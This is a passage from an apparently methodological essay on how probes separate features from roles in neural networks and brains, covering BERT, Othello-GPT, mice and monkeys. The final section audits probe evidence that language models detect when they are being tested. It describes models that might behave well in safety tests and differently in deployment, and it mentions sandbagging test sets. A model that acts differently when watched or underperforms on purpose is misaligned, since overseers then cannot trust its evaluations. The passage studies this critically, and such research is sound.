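The problem is worse for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that gave similar results. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for a word cannot depend on later words. Its vector for *onion* is therefore identical in "The onion chopped the chef", "The onion was chopped by the chef" and "The onion, the chef chopped", although the onion is the doer only in the first sentence and is the object in the last. A probe on that vector may detect only that no verb has appeared yet.

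### The same event in different constructions

Passive sentences separate the doer from the grammatical subject. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used them to test BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. The largest, Persimmon, has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Either noun in the test sentences could plausibly be the doer, as in the brain-imaging study with exchanged roles.

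| Compared with "The lawyer saved the author" | Who saved whom | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| "The author was saved by the lawyer" | Same | Different |
| "The author saved the lawyer" | Exchanged | Same |

For each of 94 sets like this one, the researchers represented each sentence with a single vector. In BERT, the vector came from a marker that the model adds to every input, and in the other models it came from the final full stop. They measured the cosine similarity between vectors, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. In all four models, the sentence with exchanged roles was closer to the original than the passive sentence was. People who rated the same pairs judged the passive sentence to be more similar to the original.

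The vectors may still encode the roles despite this result. The similarity of two vectors depends on everything they encode, so the vectors could be fully sensitive to role and still have low specificity for it.

In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues tested whether any subset of the activations carried role information. They wrote 50 sets of sentences about one person giving something to another. Each set used 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", with each person as the giver in half of the sentences. For every pair of sentences, a linear classifier used the difference between their vectors to classify whether the same person was the giver in both. The researchers trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible splits.

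Many of the classifiers beat the 50% expected from guessing, but most were right less than 60% of the time. Accuracy was highest at the fifth layer of GPT-2, where it averaged about 63% but ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions the researchers held out. So whatever the classifier had learned did not carry over reliably from one construction to another.

BERT's attention heads did much better. An attention head assigns weights that determine how much each word's vector draws on the vectors of the other words. A classifier using ten of these weights from a single head reached 79% accuracy, which hardly changed with the number of grammatical differences between the sentences. In most constructions, this head's weight from the verb to the giver was higher than its weight from the verb to the recipient. The researchers picked the head as the best of 144, which probably inflates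 its score a little, but several others also did well.

BERT therefore computes who did what to whom, even though little of this information was detectable in its vector for the whole sentence. The weak sentence-level result is consistent with the earlier probes because they read the vectors of individual nouns, and a noun's vector can mark it as the subject even if the sentence's vector doesn't summarise the event.

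The low scores are also weaker evidence than they seem that the roles are absent. Subtracting the two sentences' vectors in the opposite order reverses the sign of every number in the difference, but the answer to "Is the giver the same?" doesn't change. A linear classifier is badly suited to a question with that symmetry. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that the roles might be present in a nonlinear form or in the vectors of other words. They also didn't test models further trained on human feedback, so the results may not hold for chatbots.

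### Fillers in roles they never had in training

Another test is whether a network can use a role when an unfamiliar item fills it. *Learning to perform role-filler binding with schematic knowledge*, published in *PeerJ* in 2021, calls the item a filler. In a story about a coffee shop, Alice and Bob might be the fillers for the roles of customer and barista. To understand a new story, a network has to bind each filler to its role in that story, whatever roles the filler usually has.

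The researchers trained small networks on artificial stories, presented one word at a time. Each word was represented by a random vector of 50 numbers, so a filler's vector carried no information about its meaning. Each story ended with a query for one role, such as the poet, and the network had to produce the vector of the right filler. The researchers tested four kinds of network. The two simpler ones, a basic recurrent network and an LSTM, keep everything in one running state. The other two, Fast Weights and the differentiable neural computer (DNC), also have a separate memory that they can write to during a story.

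In the main test for this topic, four roles drew on a pool of 1,000 fillers. During training, the researchers barred each filler from one of the four roles. In the test stories, each filler appeared only in that role. If asked for the poet, a network that picked a filler it had seen as a poet in training would always be wrong. Fast Weights and the DNC were right 100% of the time, and the two simpler networks also beat chance.

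The correlation was mild, though. Each filler could still take three of the four roles in training, so if the roles were equally common, knowing the filler reduced the uncertainty about its role only from 2 bits to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The training data thus gave plenty of evidence that a filler's identity did not determine its role. The networks might have done worse if each filler had nearly always taken the same role.

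The variety of training fillers matters a great deal. In another experiment, the researchers trained the networks on only six fillers per role and then tested them on new ones. All four networks scored 0%, because they always answered with a filler from the training stories. When every training story contained newly generated fillers, Fast Weights and the DNC learned to answer queries about all six roles. The LSTM could answer only about the main character, whose name always came in the same place. Making the LSTM wider or deeper raised its accuracy to no more than 30%.

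The test with barred fillers broke the link between filler and role, but every story still followed the same sequence of events, so each role had a nearly fixed place in the story. The researchers separated role from position by moving the end of the story to the beginning. The word *perform* still came just before the poet, but no network consistently succeeded. This suggests that the networks had learned where in a story to find each filler, although the unfamiliar order may have disrupted them in other ways too.

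The researchers also decoded the fillers from the activity of the networks trained on newly generated fillers. When the query arrived, they could still recover the fillers from the separate memories of Fast Weights and the DNC, but mostly not from the running state. The DNC tended to write the filler of each role to particular locations in its memory and to read from the same locations when asked about that role. The storage location therefore encoded the role, and the filler's vector did not need to change.

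A network can bind fillers to roles correctly and still retain the usual pairings. In one test, three of the roles usually had fillers whose vectors were higher in every second number, and the other three usually had fillers whose vectors were lower there. Both Fast Weights and the DNC could handle fillers that broke this pattern. But when the researchers replaced the requested filler with a blank, the answers from Fast Weights leaned towards the usual pattern for that role, while the DNC's did not. So if a probe finds a trace of the usual pairing in a network's activations, that isn't evidence that the network lacks the actual role.

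### Colour and ownership on an Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A player must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the enclosed discs flip to the player's colour. One move can change many squares, so working out the current board from a list of moves requires computing which discs each move flipped.

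Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal Othello moves. Its input was only the sequence of squares played, with no rules and no board. The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

The researchers then probed its activations for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

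They had tested only one way of describing a disc. A disc's colour is a feature, and its role is whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

| | Black disc | White disc |
|---|---|---|
| **Black to move** | Current player's | Opponent's |
| **White to move** | Opponent's | Current player's |

On Black's turns alone, the labels "black" and "current player's" are identical, so a probe could not separate colour from ownership. Because the players alternate, ordinary games contain all four combinations of colour and ownership in roughly equal numbers. Li and colleagues therefore already had a crossed design, but ownership was not among the candidates they considered.

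In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to label each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty.

| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear, colour** | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| **Nonlinear, colour** | 88.6% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| **Linear, ownership** | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

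The linear probe for colour scored 75%, about one point more than a probe would score by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc. Over a full game, about 53% of the squares are occupied on average, so that probe would get the 47% that are empty and half of the rest, or about 47% + 27% = 74%.

### How a nonlinear probe can produce colour

A short calculation shows how a linear probe can fail to read a disc's colour when ownership is easy to read. Let *o* be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when *o* and *t* have the same sign, so its colour is the product *ot*.

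Suppose the activations encode *o* and *t* separately. A linear probe computes a score α*o* + β*t* + γ, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2γ, and so do the scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). γ would therefore have to be both positive and negative, so no linear probe can get all four cases right.

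A probe with a hidden layer needs only two units to do it. The sum

max(0, *o* + *t* − 1) + max(0, −*o* − *t* − 1)

is 1 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. The nonlinear probe can thus compute colour itself from ownership and whose turn it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the same general worry about the original experiment, that the probe may have computed the board instead of the network. For colour the worry is justified, since 98.7% accuracy is what one would expect from a network that encodes only ownership and the turn. It does not extend to the board as a whole, because a linear probe reads ownership almost perfectly.

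By the same calculation, a linear colour probe trained only on Black's turns could have scored about 99% on held-out positions from Black's turns. On White's turns, it would have mislabelled nearly every disc, calling black discs white and white discs black.

Other evidence from inside the network also fits the idea that it tracks ownership. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. With each new move, these heads switch between the odd-numbered and even-numbered moves, which suits tracking "mine" and "yours" better than tracking black and white.

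### Who placed the disc and who owns it

A probe for disc ownership might score well without any information about flips, just by detecting who played on each square, because a disc usually still belongs to whoever placed it. To measure how well this would work, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on a record of each square's history. The record included whether anyone had played there, which player it was and how many moves ago, but left out all flips.

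These classifiers, which did not use Othello-GPT, identified the colour of a square with 80% accuracy and its ownership with 81%. Garg's linear colour probe on the network's activations reached only 74%, so the record of moves is enough to explain its score. The linear ownership probe reached 99%, which leaves little doubt that the network keeps track of flips. As Garg notes, a classifier that estimated flips by some rule of thumb would score higher than 81%, but it would have to be very good to account for 99%.

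### Changing a disc inside the network

Both groups also intervened on the activations to test whether the network uses its record of the board. In 1,000 positions, they changed the network's internal record of one square and checked whether its predictions became the legal moves for the altered board. If the altered board had *N* legal moves, they took the network's *N* most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

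Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at every layer. This produced an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc produced an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without it.

Li and colleagues had already achieved 0.12 errors using their nonlinear colour probe, but this result doesn't favour colour over ownership. On any single turn, changing a disc's colour also changes its owner, so the two edits are the same. Their method worked out a new adjustment for each position, so it could push the activations one way on Black's turns and the other way on White's. The ownership method doesn't need to switch direction, because pushing a square towards "mine" makes the disc count as black when Black is to move and as white when White is.

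The intervention also worked on boards that could never arise in legal play, where Li and colleagues found an average of 0.06 errors with the intervention and 2.59 without it. The network cannot have memorised the right moves for such boards. However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes reached the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the complete board. It may have a quicker method for crowded boards, which it uses alongside one that relies on the complete board.

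### Later work on Othello networks

The finding about ownership has held up. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) builds on it and describes further work that found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, were more sceptical of probes, objecting that they can pick up spurious correlations and reveal little about how a network arranges its information overall. They trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The models' representations were very similar, and the researchers report up to 99% accuracy in matching them without paired examples. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the probes had provided.

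Agreement between models is weaker evidence about whether they encode colour or ownership, because it shows only that they learned something in common. Two networks' representations would align if both encoded colour, if both encoded ownership, or even if both recorded only the moves played.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether the network uses a common code for ownership across squares or a separate code for each square. Separate codes would be conjunctive, meaning that the activity for "my disc on D3" would have nothing in common with the activity for "my disc on E6". The usual linear probes cannot distinguish these possibilities because they learn 192 directions separately, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares.

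Lee and colleagues built a probe that learns one vector **r** for each square, one vector **f** for each state, and a map from the network's activations to a matrix **B**. It scores a state on a square as **r**ᵀ**Bf**, so the vector for "current player's" is the same across the board. This probe also reached 99% accuracy, and interventions based on it left almost no errors. It used 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes.

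Most of that saving comes from removing redundant parameters, not from sharing them across squares. Only differences between scores matter, so three states need just two directions per square, or 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 parameters for activations of 512 numbers, even with no shared structure. If the square vectors have 64 dimensions, the new probe can reproduce any set of separate linear probes. The evidence for a common code therefore comes from two other results. The probe stayed accurate when Lee and colleagues cut the square vectors to 52 dimensions, and the learned vectors reflected the layout of the board's rows and columns. The cut is modest, and the layout concerns the squares more than the discs on them. A more direct test would be to train an ownership probe on some squares and check whether its "mine" direction also works on the others.

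## Third step: score the test and read the pattern of results

A researcher can train a role probe on only the matched cells, then score its predictions against the role labels on the conflict cells. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Accuracy by role on conflict cells | What the probe follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Near 100% | Role, or something that still goes with role in the conflict cells | Which role-like property it is, such as being the subject or coming before the verb |
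| Near 0% | The feature | Whether the activations also carry role |
| Near 50% | Unclear | Whether the two factors cancel out, the code is conjunctive, or the probe has found nothing that applies to conflict items |

### Scores near 0% and near 50%

A score near 0% is as far from the 50% expected by chance as a score near 100%. A probe that gets nearly every conflict noun wrong must be picking up a systematic signal, and a one-sided test for accuracy above 50% would miss it.

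But another probe may rely on a different factor in the same activations, as in the earlier example of a network that encoded animacy more strongly than role. The activations may therefore still encode role when a probe scores 0%, because the score only shows which factor that probe learned to use.

A score near 50% has several possible causes, and scoring the two conflict cells separately helps to tell them apart. If the network encodes both factors equally strongly, their effects cancel on conflict items, so the labels depend on noise and accuracy is about 50% in both cells. A small constant offset can instead push every conflict noun to the same side of the probe's decision boundary. If the probe labels them all "subject", it gets every inanimate subject right and every animate object wrong, which also averages 50%.

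In either case, the next step is to train separate probes for role and animacy on crossed data, with equal numbers of nouns in all four cells. Neither factor now predicts the other, so the role probe would score no better than 50% if the activations carried only animacy. If both probes succeed on held-out items, the activations carry both factors. If only the animacy probe succeeds, this kind of probe cannot decode role at this layer, though role may still be present in a more complex form or elsewhere in the network.

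### A code with one unit per cell

Success on crossed data is also ambiguous. Suppose a network uses a purely conjunctive code, in which each of four units is active for only one combination of feature and role.

| Noun | The only active unit | Its weight after training on all four cells | Its weight after training on animate nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate subject | A | +1 | +1 |
| Animate object | B | −1 | −1 |
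| Inanimate subject | C | +1 | 0 |
| Inanimate object | D | −1 | 0 |

A linear role probe trained on all four cells classifies every noun correctly. It learns to label two unrelated signals, A and C, as "subject". If the probe is trained only on animate nouns, C and D are never active in its training data, and the usual penalty on large weights keeps their weights at zero. Its output is then zero for every inanimate noun, so it performs at chance on them. A probe trained on the matched cells performs at chance on the conflict cells for the same reason, which is why a conjunctive code appears in the bottom row of the outcome table.

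A third probe, trained to separate matched nouns from conflict nouns, can detect such a code. If each cell has its own unit, separating them is as easy as reading role. If animacy and role each have their own direction and the two add, no linear probe can separate matched from conflict nouns, for the same reason that no linear probe could compute a disc's colour from its ownership and the turn.

### Neurons that respond to one trial type

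Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, found neurons in mice that were much like these four units. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze that began with either black or white walls. After a delay of about a second, one wall turned black and the other white, and the mouse earned a reward by turning towards the colour it had seen at the start. The first cue (black or white) and the second (black on the left or right) made four trial types, and neither cue alone determined the correct turn. Trained mice chose correctly about 90% of the time.

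The researchers recorded calcium signals, which rise when a neuron fires, from several areas towards the back of the cortex. Neurons that carried information about both cues responded, on average, about six times as strongly on one trial type as on the others. The researchers measured this with an index of how much the effect of the second cue depended on the first, after scaling each neuron's four average responses to add up to 1. The index is 0 if the effects of the cues add and 1 if the neuron responds to a single trial type. The measured average was 0.59, close to the 6/9 − 1/9 ≈ 0.56 that responses in the ratio 6:1:1:1 would give.

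About 85% of the neurons that carried information about the correct turn early in the decision also carried information about at least one cue. A decoder trained on all four trial types could therefore read the correct turn from a population in which very few neurons signalled the turn alone.

Adaptation to the first cue might have changed the purely visual response to the second. To check for this, Kira and colleagues recorded from untrained mice that ran through the same maze and received a reward without having to choose. The few mixed neurons in these mice had an average index of only 0.27, compared with about 0.20 for shuffled data. The conjunctive responses also seem relevant to behaviour. In the retrosplenial cortex, where they were most common, the average neuron carried 86% less information about the correct turn when the mouse made a mistake.

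However, the population was not purely conjunctive. In one analysis, 640 neurons mixed the two cues, 350 carried only the first and 568 carried only the second. The last group would strongly affect a decoder trained only on trials that began with black walls. On those trials, black on the left means "turn left", so the decoder would rely partly on these neurons, which signal where the black wall is. On trials that began with white walls, the same signal means "turn right", so the decoder's accuracy should fall below 50%. If each neuron responded to a single trial type, accuracy would stay at 50%.

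### The cross-condition test

In a cross-condition test, the researcher trains a probe for one factor at one level of the other factor and tests it at another level. The usual procedure, described in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023), also holds back a tenth of the trials from the training condition for testing. Comparing the probe's scores on these trials and on the other condition shows how much accuracy drops when the condition changes.

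Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, gave the test its current name, cross-condition generalisation performance. They average the score over all ways of choosing the training and test conditions and call a variable "abstract" if the average is reliably higher than a random arrangement of the conditions would produce.

Their geometric argument is that if role has its own direction in the activations, the step from object to subject is the same for animate and inanimate nouns, so a boundary learned on one group also divides the other. If each combination of animacy and role instead has its own unit, the step is (1, −1, 0, 0) for animate nouns and (0, 0, 1, −1) for inanimate ones. These steps are perpendicular, so a boundary across one does not separate subjects from objects in the other group. A companion metric, the parallelism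 score, measures how closely such steps align.

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of two monkeys. The animals had learned how to respond to four images and which responses earned juice. These rules changed without warning between two contexts, giving eight combinations of image and context. Eight conditions can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. An ordinary decoder could recover nearly all of these divisions, but only a few passed the cross-condition test.

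The two scores could differ greatly. Just after an image appeared, a decoder identified the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but its cross-condition score was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, before the response to the image began, ordinary accuracy was also about 90% and the cross-condition score was about 80%. Context had been abstract in the dorsolateral area before the image appeared, so the code also changed within a trial.

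An artificial network showed a similar pattern. The researchers trained it to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was even and whether it was greater than 4. A decoder could recover all 35 divisions of the digits from the last hidden layer, but only the two divisions the network was trained to report passed the cross-condition test.

The link to behaviour is less clear. When the monkeys made errors, the cross-condition score for context fell significantly in all three areas, by 0.107, 0.069 and 0.065. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053, but these drops had much larger uncertainty and were not significant. The two sets of drops are too similar to show that the monkeys' performance depended more on the format of the information than on its amount.

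### Why transfer does not prove a shared code

A probe can transfer between two conditions even if they share only part of their activity. *Relating the Neural Representations of Vocalized, Mimed, and Imagined Speech* (2026) illustrates this with a simple linear model. Imagined speech involves planning, mimed speech adds mouth movement, and vocalised speech adds sound. A decoder trained on mimed speech can work on vocalised speech because the planning and movement signals occur in both.

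Failure to transfer is also limited evidence. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) points out that a linear transformation may relate two codes without preserving the axis the decoder uses. In the four-unit example, swapping A with C and B with D turns one role code into the other, yet a probe trained on one is useless on the other.

Soto and Narasiwodeyar, in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, raise a more serious objection for brain scans. A voxel sums the activity of many neurons, which can make a conjunctive code look shared. Suppose one voxel contains units A and C from the table above and another contains B and D. Every subject activates the first voxel and every object activates the second, whether the noun is animate or not. A role decoder trained on animate nouns would transfer perfectly to inanimate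 ones, although none of the four units encodes role independently of animacy.

They demonstrated the problem in the primary visual cortex, where earlier research had shown that neurons don't encode position independently of orientation. Five people viewed striped patches in a scanner. A classifier learned to tell two positions apart using patches of one orientation, then did so at every other orientation, in every participant (*p* < 0.001 each time). Position varies across the cortex on about the scale of a voxel, while orientation varies on a much finer scale that the voxels average away, so the classifier could succeed even without an invariant neural code for position. Its success would usually be taken as evidence that the area has such a code.

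Some neurons in this area do ignore orientation, so Soto and Narasiwodeyar also simulated a code with no sharing. The classifier still transferred at every noise level that allowed it to decode anything. However, they had chosen the simulated voxels to produce this result. To argue that the problem is common, they calculated that with ten types of neuron and four stimuli, the measurements that give perfect false invariance span 80% of the available dimensions. This overstates the case, because spanning most of the dimensions doesn't make such measurements likely. A plane spans two of the three dimensions of a room, but a randomly chosen point has no chance of lying exactly on it. The visual-cortex data are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

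Their remedy is to add a second test, for whether the classifier's output changes with the condition, and to read the two together.

| | Output does not change significantly | Output changes significantly |
|---|---|---|
| **Transfer above chance** | Mostly shared code likely | Inconclusive |
| **No transfer above chance** | Inconclusive | Mostly conjunctive code likely |

The second test works best on the full distribution of the classifier's scores, because the scores can shift while accuracy stays near 100%. For position, comparing accuracies showed no change in any of the five participants, but comparing distributions showed changes in all five, and in 17 of 20 analyses. This changed the verdict from a false "shared" to "inconclusive".

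Reading a network's activations directly avoids the averaging within voxels. The rest of the criticism still applies, because accuracy on new conditions can be above chance with anything from a slight overlap between the codes to an identical code.

### When the factors cannot be fully crossed

Sometimes a researcher cannot produce enough conflict items, because the data come from natural speech or an animal controls its own movements. Regression can then estimate how much each factor contributes beyond the others. The encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability* predicts a model's activations from several groups of properties at once, then leaves out one group and measures how much the unexplained variance increases.

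Ordinary probes of wav2vec2, a model of spoken language, identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But leaving out the speaker's identity harmed the reconstruction less than leaving out the speech sounds did. In both BERT and wav2vec2, leaving out grammatical properties increased the unexplained variance even when the probe had information about the words, which counts against the idea that probes detect grammar only through vocabulary.

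The conclusion depends on how well the listed properties capture the rival explanations. The probe represents each word by a fixed vector from a separate model, fastText. If BERT encodes something about a word that this vector omits, the analysis may attribute it to grammatical labels that covary with it. The method also assumes linear relationships and gives larger groups of properties an advantage. For one version of wav2vec2, compressing the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 reduced their measured contribution to about 57% of its original value.

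This method uses a form of variance partitioning, which divides the explained variance into a part unique to each factor and a part that either could explain. Suppose a unit's activity encodes only role, without noise, and both factors are balanced. If the correlation between the factors is *r*, role alone explains all the variance and animacy alone explains *r*². The part unique to role is therefore 1 − *r*², which also determines how fast the errors grow in the earlier variance formula.

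| Correlation *r* | Unique to role | Unique to animacy | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.39 | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0% | 64% |
| 0.98 | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

For a unit that encodes only animacy, the two middle columns would swap and the shared column would stay the same. The shared part therefore cannot be used to tell the two encodings apart, and it is the only part left when *r* = 1.

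Another approach replaces the correlated variables with uncorrelated ones. In *Amplitude modulations of cortical sensory responses in pulsatile evidence accumulation*, Koay, Thiberge and colleagues (2020) recorded from mice that ran down a virtual corridor and turned towards the side where more towers had appeared. A mouse about to turn right also tends to face right, so its choice covaried with its viewing angle. The researchers replaced six such variables with the six uncorrelated combinations closest to them. Each combination correlated above 0.85 with its original, and decoding accuracy was only a little lower.

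This worked because the original correlations were low. For two standardised variables with correlation *r*, the new version of role has a correlation of ½(√(1 + *r*) + √(1 − *r*)) with the original role and ½(√(1 + *r*) − √(1 − *r*)) with the original animacy. At *r* = 0.39, these are 0.98 and 0.20. At *r* = 0.80, they are 0.89 and 0.45, so activity that encodes only animacy would still partly predict the new role variable. As *r* approaches 1, both approach 0.71, so the new variable reflects role and animacy equally.

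In a more direct test, Koay and colleagues fixed the viewing angle for most of the run and could still decode the upcoming choice about as well. They contrast their results with an earlier task in which choice was highly correlated with viewing angle and position, and seemed to add little to an explanation of activity in the parietal cortex. That earlier result may reflect the correlation in the task more than how the parietal cortex represents choice.

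Regression methods that select variables need the same caution. *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Livi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used LASSO, which penalises the total size of the weights and so reduces many of them to zero. LASSO assigned two or more of seven decision variables to about half of the neurons. Because the task made some variables covary, the researchers first measured those correlations and used them as the baseline for interpreting correlations among the weights. If two variables were identical, LASSO could move weight from one to the other without changing the fit or the penalty, so its selection would be arbitrary.

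### Choosing what counts as chance

Whether any of these scores is significant depends on the null model, which specifies the scores to expect if the hypothesis is false. Shuffling the labels of individual trials simulates activity with no information about the factor. That is the wrong null for a cross-condition test, because a conjunctive code contains plenty of information about the factor. Bernardi and colleagues instead placed the conditions at random positions in the space of neural activity and ran the test on those.

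The difference matters most when there are few conditions. Suppose a researcher trains a role probe on animate nouns and tests it on inanimate ones, and noise is low enough that all the nouns in a cell fall on the same side of the boundary. If each of the two test cells is equally likely to fall on either side, independently of the other, the probe scores 100% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 0% a quarter of the time. Testing thousands of nouns would make a lucky 100% look highly significant, although the test has only two independent outcomes.

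Paired items create another problem. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) studied whether the activations of Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model, carry information about a path the model does not choose. Each prompt described a small network of states with rewards, and the model chose between two opening moves. In an early version, the unchosen path had only one possible state at the step of interest, so a control could find the chosen state and pick the other. The control got both members of a pair right 81.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the probe.

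The revised test put two candidate states on the unchosen path, and only one of them led to a reward. A paired prompt swapped the two states and left the best move unchanged. Sion first planned to count a pair as a success if the probe was right both times, and to compare the success rate with 25%, the rate expected by chance if the two guesses are independent.

| Answers from a probe with no information | Right on both prompts | Right on the average prompt |
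|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0% | 50% |
| Independent | 25% | 50% |
| Always opposite | 50% | 50% |

When Sion simulated uninformed probes whose answers were always opposite, the rule yielded a discovery in 100% of the simulations. The same problem can arise with pairs of nouns. If a researcher forces a probe to label one noun in each sentence "subject" and the other "object", a probe that only guesses will get both right half of the time.

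Sion corrected the rule before recording the activations for this test. The new rule compared accuracy on single prompts with 50%, the expected accuracy for all three kinds of guessing. Because related prompts can give similar results, it averaged the results within each family of prompts, then randomly reversed the signs of the families' deviations from 50% to see how large an average deviation could arise by chance. In 5,000 simulated data sets of each kind, the false-positive rate was 2.46% for independent guesses and 2.24% for opposite ones, close to the intended 2.5%.

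With that rule, the probe identified the continuation of the unchosen path 52.1% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing (*p* = 0.18, from 141 families). An earlier round had given 47.9%, but Sion treated it as inconclusive because the same kind of probe identified the first state on the *chosen* path, out of twelve candidates, only 39.9% of the time. In the later round that check reached 88.6%, so the method could at least read similar information. The result applies only to this probe and these activations, and the model may still represent the unchosen path in another form or at another position in the text.

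## A worked audit: do probes show that a model knows it is being tested?

Researchers have used probes to support the claim that language models can tell tests from deployment (ordinary use), an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that recognised safety tests could behave well in them and differently elsewhere, which would make their results misleading.

A probe can be used without asking the model anything. Asking it directly whether it is being tested is awkward because the question itself mentions testing, so *EvalDetectBench* (2026) includes three indirect questions among the 20 it appends to a transcript.

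### The probe evidence from 2025

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built a difference-of-means probe for Llama 3.3 70B. They used about 200 yes/no questions, such as whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation, and recorded its activations for each question once with the answer yes and once with the answer no. They built the probe from these activations and scored each new prompt by averaging the probe's output over all the prompt's tokens.

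They tested the yes/no probe on 400 prompts labelled "testing" or "deployment" from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), and it reached an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. Another of their probes, trained on textbook reasoning questions and real user requests, scored 0.794. They concluded that the yes/no probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than spurious correlations.

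Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that other researchers use to test for deception. It classified as tests 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading scenario, 94% of the prompts about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 81% of a set of role-playing prompts, and 37% of a set in which lying is advantageous. They inferred that the model already represents many deception tests as artificial.

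*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same method to models of many sizes and reported that the scores rise with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no such smooth rise in 11 models.

### Format and purpose covary

Test prompts usually come from benchmarks, which have a fixed layout, such as a question with four lettered options. Deployment prompts come from chat logs, where people write however they like. The format of a prompt is a feature, because it is visible in the text. Its purpose is a role, because the same arithmetic problem may be a test item or a question from a parent helping with homework.

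The yes/no probe avoids this problem in training, since each pair contains the same question and differs only in the answer. The problem returns when the probe is scored on the SAD set, where the test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real requests. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier only on which words each prompt contained, and it separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as *choices* pointed to a test, and words such as *write* and *me* pointed to deployment. Noël notes that comparing this classifier with the probe isn't fair, because only the classifier was trained on SAD labels. But its score shows that length and special characters were poor proxies for the surface differences between the classes.

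Nguyen and colleagues also tried their probes on other collections, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT). These collections are new to the probe but keep the usual pairing of format and purpose. The errors suggest that the probe responds to format. It tended to classify more structured prompts as tests, and it misclassified some real users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark items.

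### Crossing format with purpose

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a data set with all four combinations:

- **Tests in benchmark format** came from GSM8K and two collections of exam questions, MMLU and ARC.
- **User requests in free form** came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT.
- **User requests in benchmark format** were ShareGPT requests that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
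- **Tests in free form** were opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue.

The "standard" probe was trained only on the matched cells, which are benchmark tests and free-form requests, while the "paired" probe was trained on all four cells. Both were logistic regressions on the last-token activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The top rows of the table give the predictions of three candidate encodings, and the rows below them give the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

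| | Test, benchmark format | Test, free form | Request, free form | Request, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **If the probe follows format** | High | Low | Low | High |
| **If it follows purpose** | High | High | Low | Low |
| **If it follows source (ShareGPT or not)** | High | High | Low | Low |
| **Standard probe** | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| **Paired probe** | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

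When scored by purpose, the standard probe is right on almost every matched item. On the conflict cells, it is right for 0% of the free-form tests and 5.5% of the reformatted requests. Accuracy this close to zero shows that the probe follows the feature, format, rather than purpose. The other layers gave almost the same figures. The probe was also likely to follow format because properties that alter a whole passage tend to be strongly encoded, while safety-related ones tend to be weakly encoded.

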